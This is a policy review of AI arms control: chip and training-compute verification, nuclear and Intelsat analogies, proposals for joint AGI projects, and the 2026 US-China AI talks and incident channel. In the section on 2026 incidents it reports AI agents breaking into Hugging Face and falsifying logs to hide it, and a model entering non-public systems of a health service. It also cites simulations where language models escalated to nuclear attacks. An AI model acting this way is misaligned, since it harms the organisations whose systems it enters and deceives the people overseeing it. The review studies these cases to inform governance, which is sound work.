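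Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their dead zone, which seems right for AI as a whole. Distinguishability is low because the same model can help a hospital or an army, and integration is high because a data centre may hold the secrets of hundreds of organisations. But whether AI falls in the dead zone depends on the stage of development.

Limits on making AI chips and training large models could be checked somewhat like limits on building missiles. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have much more high-speed memory and special circuits for the mathematics of AI. A very large training run needs many of these chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. A finished model is more like a microbe, because people can copy it easily and its danger depends on what they do with it. A treaty that banned only harmful uses would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons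 Convention.

Treaty drafters can make inspections easier and less intrusive. MIRI's draft limits both military and civilian training, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. It also asks states to keep AI chips away from other computers where possible, which would reduce what inspectors see by accident. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1991 START treaty similarly kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. Such rules make AI easier to control but burden harmless work. Better algorithms will gradually make training harder to detect, so a limit on the largest training runs is most practical while those runs still need enormous numbers of chips.

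### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is mostly software and has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, and progress is very fast. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima.

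Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. In her view, it supplies ideas such as deterrence, shows the risk of plans that rivals will see as unfair, and makes it easier to discuss ambitious proposals, such as an international AI agency based on the IAEA. Most works that discuss this proposal also stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software.

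The argument is reasonable, but Hatz included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so most came from researchers who already thought the comparison was worth making. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether it leads to good policy.

One of the more useful parallels is between chips and uranium, because both are physical materials that a programme needs. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles a finished model that anyone can download. Of the works Hatz covers, some express doubt that inspectors could ever check AI as well as they check nuclear weapons, while a 2023 study by Baker argues that they could come close if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared in advance.

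According to Hatz's summary of their 2022 work on military AI, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth recognised that it would be hard to ban military AI in general or to inspect software, and preferred limits on specific, well-defined capabilities. Both sides would have to want such a limit, and checking compliance would have to be technically possible. One example might be a rule against letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. Governments could probably agree on such limits more easily than on MIRI's, but these limits would do little to slow the companies that train the largest models.

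Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that diplomats cannot solve the technical problems alone. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could identify a banned missile by measuring neutrons, but there is no equally objective test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Research into what happens inside a model has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

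Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. The models were ordinary commercial ones, and a simulation cannot show what an army would let an AI do. Even so, the results are a good reason to study how such systems behave before military staff rely on them.

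The case for involving AI researchers is strong, since most of the unfinished verification methods pose engineering problems. A limit on computing is possible only because the leading models still need thousands of chips. Fujimoto and Benz are therefore less convincing when they repeat the claim that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, though this is true of some ideas. They also suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and that states could begin with confidence-building measures.

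### Objections to an enforced limit

Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on the risk of human extinction, and people who think this risk is tiny will see little reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept such odds. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that their estimates are right. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

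Others would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Supporters of early limits reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips are spreading in the meantime. This is a good argument for developing ways to inspect early, but a weaker one for imposing the full limits now, because that would also mean giving up useful technology.

Some AI companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research needed to make later systems safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it. They call the plan a gamble, but there is little direct evidence for either view.

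A government could also abuse the power to inspect data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, since superintelligence could give enormous power to as few as one to ten people. Their argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. But the draft's surveillance powers would exist from the start, even if that expectation proved wrong.

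Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit of this kind can last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use inspection to understand the most advanced models and prepare defences before similar abilities become widely available. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so much that defences would come too late. They rely on the ban on research to make the limit last. But that ban would be the hardest part to check, because checking it would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. A temporary limit that allows time to prepare defences therefore looks more practical than one meant to last for decades.

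Some critics think the draft is too weak. If the chips still exist, a country could leave the agreement and quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they hope that strong enforcement would deter countries from leaving.

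Declaring the location of every large data centre would also give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same danger. But MIRI's draft treats the ability to disable chips as an advantage, so a government that feared an attack would have more reason than usual to hide some of its data centres.

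Countries outside the council might also object, because two states would control a technology that everyone uses. Hatz notes that critics already accuse the nuclear treaties of dividing the world in this way. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to computing. They also propose a staged version that would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add binding limits later.

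## Proposals to build advanced AI jointly

MIRI's draft treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence for decades. Other researchers propose letting one international project continue the work under shared control. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the most capable people. No governments have yet agreed to build AGI together, so the evidence comes from older joint programmes.

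The plans follow different models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single body with a monopoly on advanced AI, much like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Other plans copy CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since 1954. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites.

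In the table, the entries on leaving are mostly inferences from the other rules.

| | MAGIC | A laboratory like CERN | A coalition like Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any state that signs, perhaps starting with the United States, China and a few others | European states, or any states that want to pay for safety research | A small group of democracies, with the United States holding a majority |
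| Who controls the models | The consortium | Depends on the version, though CERN itself publishes its results | The project, with members dividing control of the weights |
| What a state loses by leaving | Its share of the benefits and its supply of AI chips | Its access to the laboratory | Its votes, its returns and its access to the models |
| What is illegal outside | Training above a set amount of computing | Nothing | Training the most advanced models |

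### One project with a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. They want to allow such training only in one closely watched place, MAGIC. In 2023 they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. They would also keep a register of AI chips and stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

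MAGIC would start by trying to build models that are no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it failed, it would stop until researchers learned something new. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A new medical discovery costs almost nothing to share with one more country, so MAGIC could give its early results to every member. Members would later have to agree on how to divide the profits from more general systems.

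Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether governments would accept the ban, the issue on which the 1946 plan failed. Their threshold is also outdated, because dozens of models already exceed it and would be outside the control of a monopoly that began today.

### A laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN's member states pay according to their national income and can leave by giving notice. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. No treaty stops other countries from building a rival particle accelerator, but few want to pay for one.

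Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as examples of joint projects that control a technology by owning a machine that nobody else has. The comparison with AI is weak because several companies already own the data centres they need. A joint AI laboratory would therefore have no natural monopoly, and it would have to compete with these companies unless rival development were banned.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and called the partnership with industry "akin to a CERN for AI". The aim was to let European scientists and companies train very large models, which they would presumably own themselves. The plan is meant to help Europe catch up with the United States and China, and it places no limits on anyone's AI development.

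Other researchers want an international project like CERN that works only on safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested a project that would give leading safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. They cautioned that companies might refuse to share their best models for security reasons, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

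CERN's openness suits a safety laboratory better than it suits a project that builds AGI. Other countries can use a published method for testing models without weakening anyone, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of controlling it. A safety laboratory also gives members little reason to race each other, so it could start without any limits on AI development, though it would not slow development either.

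### How Intelsat divided votes and money

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but President Kennedy's government preferred an international one. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites.

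Each member's share reflected its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The share determined the member's votes and the capital it had to invest. In a hypothetical $200 million system, a country with an 8% share would invest $16 million, cast 8% of the votes and receive 8% of the returns. It would pay separately for the calls it sent. Members also got free access to the system's inventions and technical data.

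The traffic count included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (Cutting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the original share was probably closer to 61%.)

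The United States had more than half the votes, enough to block any decision but not to make the important ones alone. For fourteen kinds of decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States and those three countries could decide without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

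European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms partly because those terms were temporary. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and gave COMSAT's management role to Intelsat after a transition. It also let members set up separate regional systems, which the first agreement had ruled out.

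Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on this history to propose a project founded by a small group of democracies, which would invite other countries to invest. Each country's votes would depend on its ownership share, and the United States would hold 52%. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. They would also divide control of the computers and the model weights so that no government could use the finished system alone.

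The American majority is meant to make the plan acceptable in Washington, where the main alternative is a purely American AGI. In return for sharing control, the United States would get help with the cost, allied researchers, and more influence over how other countries use AI. Forethought also argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. This is persuasive for chips, which depend on Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

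Intelsat is a weaker precedent for the promise to renegotiate. European governments could accept a poor deal in 1964 because they expected a better one later. The United States' lead in satellites did not give it the power to refuse them that better deal, but a lead in AGI might. If the project succeeded before the permanent talks, the United States, with 52% of the votes, might no longer need its partners. The smaller members would therefore have to get their safeguards at the start, which would give the United States less reason to sign.

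Forethought acknowledges that the stakes are higher for AGI than they were for Intelsat, and that AGI's military uses are more important. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems outside Intelsat. If they insisted on doing the same with AI, the joint project would not have a monopoly.

### Whether limits have to come first

*Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing, and argues that the cap would let MAGIC do its research without getting caught in a race. As a hypothetical example, if a cautious joint project expected to build AGI in six years, and a member could use what it had learned to build it alone in four, every member would have a reason to leave, and to leave early in case another did. Promises to share the benefits would not help much, because the first to finish could keep all the benefits. On this view, the members need an enforced cap before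 they can work carefully without the risk of being overtaken.

Supporters of starting with the project reply that states will not accept a limit unless they get something in return. Most countries have no chance of building AGI themselves, and a ban alone would leave them dependent on whoever already has the best models. A share in a joint project would give them access and a vote. Intelsat's members similarly accepted a rule against regional systems as part of a bargain that also gave them satellites and technical data. Even Hausenloy and colleagues, who want the ban immediately, describe membership of MAGIC as a core incentive for states to take part.

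Some proposals combine several measures in one package. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, in which member states would regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to states that stayed out. In the same review, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that any such deal is close. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The major powers do not yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

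A joint AGI project that included both the United States and China would need an enforceable limit from its first day, because each country has companies that train leading AI models and might hope to win alone. ITER and Apollo-Soyuz needed no arms control agreement to begin, but no country could have gained much by secretly racing ahead of its partners to a fusion reactor or a docking system. The offer of shared benefits matters more for other countries, which have less to give up and might otherwise host data centres for someone who wanted to avoid the limit.

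### Keeping the option to stop

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. She does not say whether it would be a good idea. She argues that its leaders should be able to give up the race if they find that nobody can build AGI safely in the time available, and that they should prepare from the start for an agreement with rivals to delay AGI.

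One team would develop ways to verify compliance with such an agreement, including controls built into AI chips, and would work on shared standards with other countries. Another would track rivals' progress and plan for emergencies, such as the theft of the project's model weights, a threat of military action or the discovery of a risk that the project could not manage. Both teams would be useful even if no agreement were reached, and they could start long before a rival was ready to negotiate.

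The project's technical staff would report to its leaders at fixed intervals, after every set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Either the staff or the leaders could order an emergency pause. To continue past certain checkpoints, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could refuse to let them train a new model.

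For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These rules would allow the project to stop, but its purpose would make that unlikely. A government would probably found it to reach AGI before China, and the same government would have to decide whether the warnings were serious enough to let China catch up. The board would help only if its members were willing to overrule the President who wanted the project. Work on verification faces less of this pressure because it offers a way to halt both countries' projects.

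### Who would hold the power

A monopoly on AGI could give whoever ran it enormous power. Forethought treats this as an argument for an international project, since other governments could help prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Their ability to do so depends on whether they could enforce their votes. If most of the computers were in the United States, American officials could ignore a vote they had lost. The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries to deal with a similar risk. Dividing the model weights among the members is the closest equivalent, but they would also have to stop the host from training a new model on the same machines.

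China would be outside a coalition of democracies, and it has more reason to object than the Soviet Union had with Intelsat. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that any AI plan that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. An American-led project with a ban on everyone else closely fits that description.

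A joint project that starts without China could admit it later, as Intelsat's permanent agreement was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. But the prospect of joining later is a weak incentive if other members have already made the important decisions. MAGIC avoids this problem by suggesting the United States and China as its first sponsors, but this would put two governments that spy on each other in charge of the same secrets.

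### Stolen weights and faster progress

MAGIC's facility would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would know only their own part of the work. They would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. However, some of those people were Soviet spies, which weakens the example. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, expects that important ideas would leak from an AI project even if it had the security of Los Alamos.

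Adding members to a joint project would create more ways for secrets to leak. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard or impossible in a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wider membership conflicts with security, so they would let many countries join the ban but admit few to the most advanced research. Fewer people could then steal the weights, but the trade-off between transparency and security would remain, because the excluded members would have to trust the others about what the laboratory was doing.

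AI companies may also be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help, according to a RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. A well-guarded international site might therefore be more secure than several companies, though probably less secure than an equally well-guarded national site.

Pooling the best researchers and chips might also bring dangerous AI sooner. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that some safety research could have this effect. For instance, a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest models much more capable if someone applied it to them. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that MAGIC check its findings carefully before sharing them, even with member states. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger because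 it encourages competitors to release immature systems earlier.

A joint project's effect on the speed of AI development depends mostly on whether development outside the project is effectively banned. With such a ban, the project would probably slow progress, because its managers would have no rivals to beat. Without one, it would add to the competition and might supply its rivals with ideas.

### Committees and delay

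ITER's long delays make it a discouraging model for a field that moves as fast as AI. Intelsat, by contrast, launched a satellite within a year of its founding and reached global coverage within five. One company managed the work, and members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms could match others on price and quality. ITER probably lost time because its members duplicated each other's work, and an AI project could avoid that duplication.

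Satellites were also easier to build than fusion reactors, and American engineers already knew how to build them. COMSAT had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the organisation was founded. An AI project would likewise start with existing technology if it built on the leading companies' models, but it would then depend heavily on those companies.

Some delay is intentional in the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). The greater worry is that a single laboratory would try too few ideas, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership could be used instead. In a coalition formed to stay ahead of China, a slow committee could destroy the project, because the United States would be the member best able to leave and finish alone.

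### Safety research between rivals

Rivals could also work together on selected safety problems while keeping their main AI programmes separate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines the risks that joint research might help a rival build more dangerous systems, reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by tampering with shared equipment. It concludes that research on verification and on common protocols for safe development may be suitable for cooperation.

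Verification is a sensible subject for joint work because both sides need to trust the result. If American engineers alone designed a device for checking Chinese data centres, China would suspect that it was also a spying tool. American and Soviet scientists had a similar reason to measure each other's nuclear explosions together in 1988. But people who study how to detect cheating also learn how to avoid detection, so even this work has some risk.

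The history of nuclear safety suggests that cooperation gets harder as the technology gets more complicated. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, he found that the success of these attempts depended largely on complexity and trust. Governments can share a simple idea in conversation, but sharing a complex system requires engineers to work side by side, and each side then risks revealing secrets about its weapons. For AI, this favours agreeing on how to report accidents over jointly examining a leading model's internals.

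A research programme of this kind needs no monopoly and no votes, and either government can end it without losing much. It would therefore be much easier to start than MAGIC, but would do little by itself to stop a race. Its main value would be preparing the tools needed for a later limit.

### The Quad's AI partnership

The foreign ministers of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) announced a joint AI programme in Atlanta on 31 October 2026. They said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial help to widen access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific. According to The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*, their statement did not specify how much each country would pay or how they would divide the money. The ministers also agreed to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware.

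The four leaders endorsed the programme, officially named the Super Intelligence Accelerator, in Manila on 17 November. In Australia, India and Japan, "Super Intelligence" just means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), so the name does not imply a joint AGI project. The Accelerator is meant to coordinate and fund AI access, deployment and technical assistance. The leaders announced no shared model or laboratory, and no limit on what any of the four countries may build.

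The sum is also small for AI development. $85 million would buy about 2,800 H100 chips at $30,000 each, roughly 2% of the 145,000 in the earlier example of a leading training run. The Accelerator is currently an aid programme that may help American and allied companies find customers.

President Trump said in Manila that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", according to The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows*. Meanwhile, new American export rules had made it harder for buyers in South-east Asia to get advanced AI chips. The aid and the restrictions resemble two parts of Chips for Peace, namely benefits for partners and controls on chips, but the Quad has not adopted the part that requires members to accept limits on their own AI companies.

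## Talks between the United States and China on AI in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two months later, according to an American official, their leaders agreed that people should take part in any major military decision involving AI. These steps are confidence-building measures, since they do not limit what either country may build.

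The AI talks began while nuclear arms control was lapsing. The New START treaty of 2010, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

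Several incidents that summer made AI talks look more urgent. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by the broadcaster VOA. In June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached any patient records (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

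Neither incident involved China. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if one country's agents got into the other's infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government could show that it had not ordered an attack.

### The September agreement

The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024. It produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi came to Washington in September.

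After the Washington summit, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
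| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

"Super intelligence" here just means AI, as it does in the name of the Quad's programme. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text. This difference has little practical effect while the two sides are only talking, but it would matter more in a binding agreement, as the dispute over the word "laboratories" did at Reykjavik.

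### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human control.

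The presidents talked for about an hour. The Chinese government reported afterwards that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that at least minimal safety measures would be good. When reporters asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or dates (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

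Bessent made the most specific claim, also on 20 November, when he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reported that neither government put this in a written statement.

It is also unclear what the promise requires. In the same interview Bessent spoke of people being involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would cover much more than major operations. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that a commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike, and the American government has not said which would be enough. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers less than the new promise but is clearer, because a nuclear launch is a single, recognisable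 decision.

The promise restricts what armies do rather than what they possess, which is the kind of rule Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies like AI. But it would be very hard to check, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. An army could therefore keep a person in the process, as promised, and still leave most of the judgement to AI.

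Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi the same afternoon for the first meeting of all three. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation. Their "Declaration toward Peace" repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but it included no weapons cuts and no timetable for negotiating any, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). Putin said all three broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, had said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

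### Tighter chip controls

Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that the best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. He also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

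The United States imposes these controls on China without accepting any limit itself, so they are not arms control. They could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Plans to limit training compute depend on tracking chips from a few known factories, most of them in countries friendly to Washington. Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip industry, and Trump acknowledged that if American companies did not sell to China, "they'll make them themselves". China would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the restrictions give it more reason to hurry. If it succeeds, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

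On the other hand, the controls may slow Chinese AI enough to make American leaders more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the discussions. But the lead also makes Chinese leaders less likely to accept a limit, because a limit could leave China permanently behind.

### What an incident channel has to define

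The governments first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The break-in at the Australian health service would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials ignored them, while a high one might delay the first alert until after the damage was done.

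Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a reason to report an accident, because its rival might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but no reason to report its own attack. For deliberate attacks, the channel would mostly let the victim ask questions and the other side deny responsibility.

Both governments also need a way to learn about incidents. Private companies run the leading American models, so they will usually know first. Triolo said each country would need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government before the two governments could agree on when to tell each other about them. Companies may hesitate to report an accident, since it can lead to lawsuits or lower the share price.

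The channel also needs people to answer it. Triolo suggested a dedicated technical staff, perhaps at each country's existing AI safety institute. Sisson thought that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to set thresholds and act on the results, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

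Even a well-staffed channel would face a mild form of the transparency-security trade-off. To make an alert useful, the sender has to describe what the AI did and how it got out, which also shows a rival what the model can do and which safeguards failed. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the recipient may not believe the alert.

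### The 1963 hotline and the incidents-at-sea agreement

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That hotline was actually a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

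The hotline agreement did not define an emergency, but each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the link to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. He did not want Moscow to think that the United States was joining the war.

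The hotline could work without a definition of a crisis because leaders can recognise one between nuclear powers. An AI incident, by contrast, may start as strange activity on a hospital's network, and the engineers who notice it may not know which country it came from. Most such incidents would not need a president's attention.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is therefore a closer model. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. On 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, the two governments agreed on rules for how their navies behaved, without either giving up any ships. Ships had to keep clear of each other and could not stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The two sides adopted common signals, passed on reports of incidents through their naval attachés, and met every year to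 review how the rules were working.

An AI agreement could copy the list of forbidden acts and the yearly review by specialists. It would be harder to apply, because a warship has a flag and a captain who answers to the navy, while an AI agent may belong to a company that does not know what the agent is doing. The agents at Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done.

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, US and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI forum on this model. Government engineers, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set procedures for alerts, and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if meetings are regular,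 the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

The maritime talks only partly support this. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. If China treats the AI channel as a favour it can withdraw in a dispute, its officials may not answer when an alert matters most. This would be less likely if technical staff ran the AI forum and used it for small incidents every few weeks.

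### Pressure to slow down, and resistance

Some people in the AI industry want much more than a channel. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it has little reason to slow down if its competitors don't.

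On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned in an essay that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. He said researchers would have to leave the "default path", but he did not call for a halt in the passages VOA quotes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

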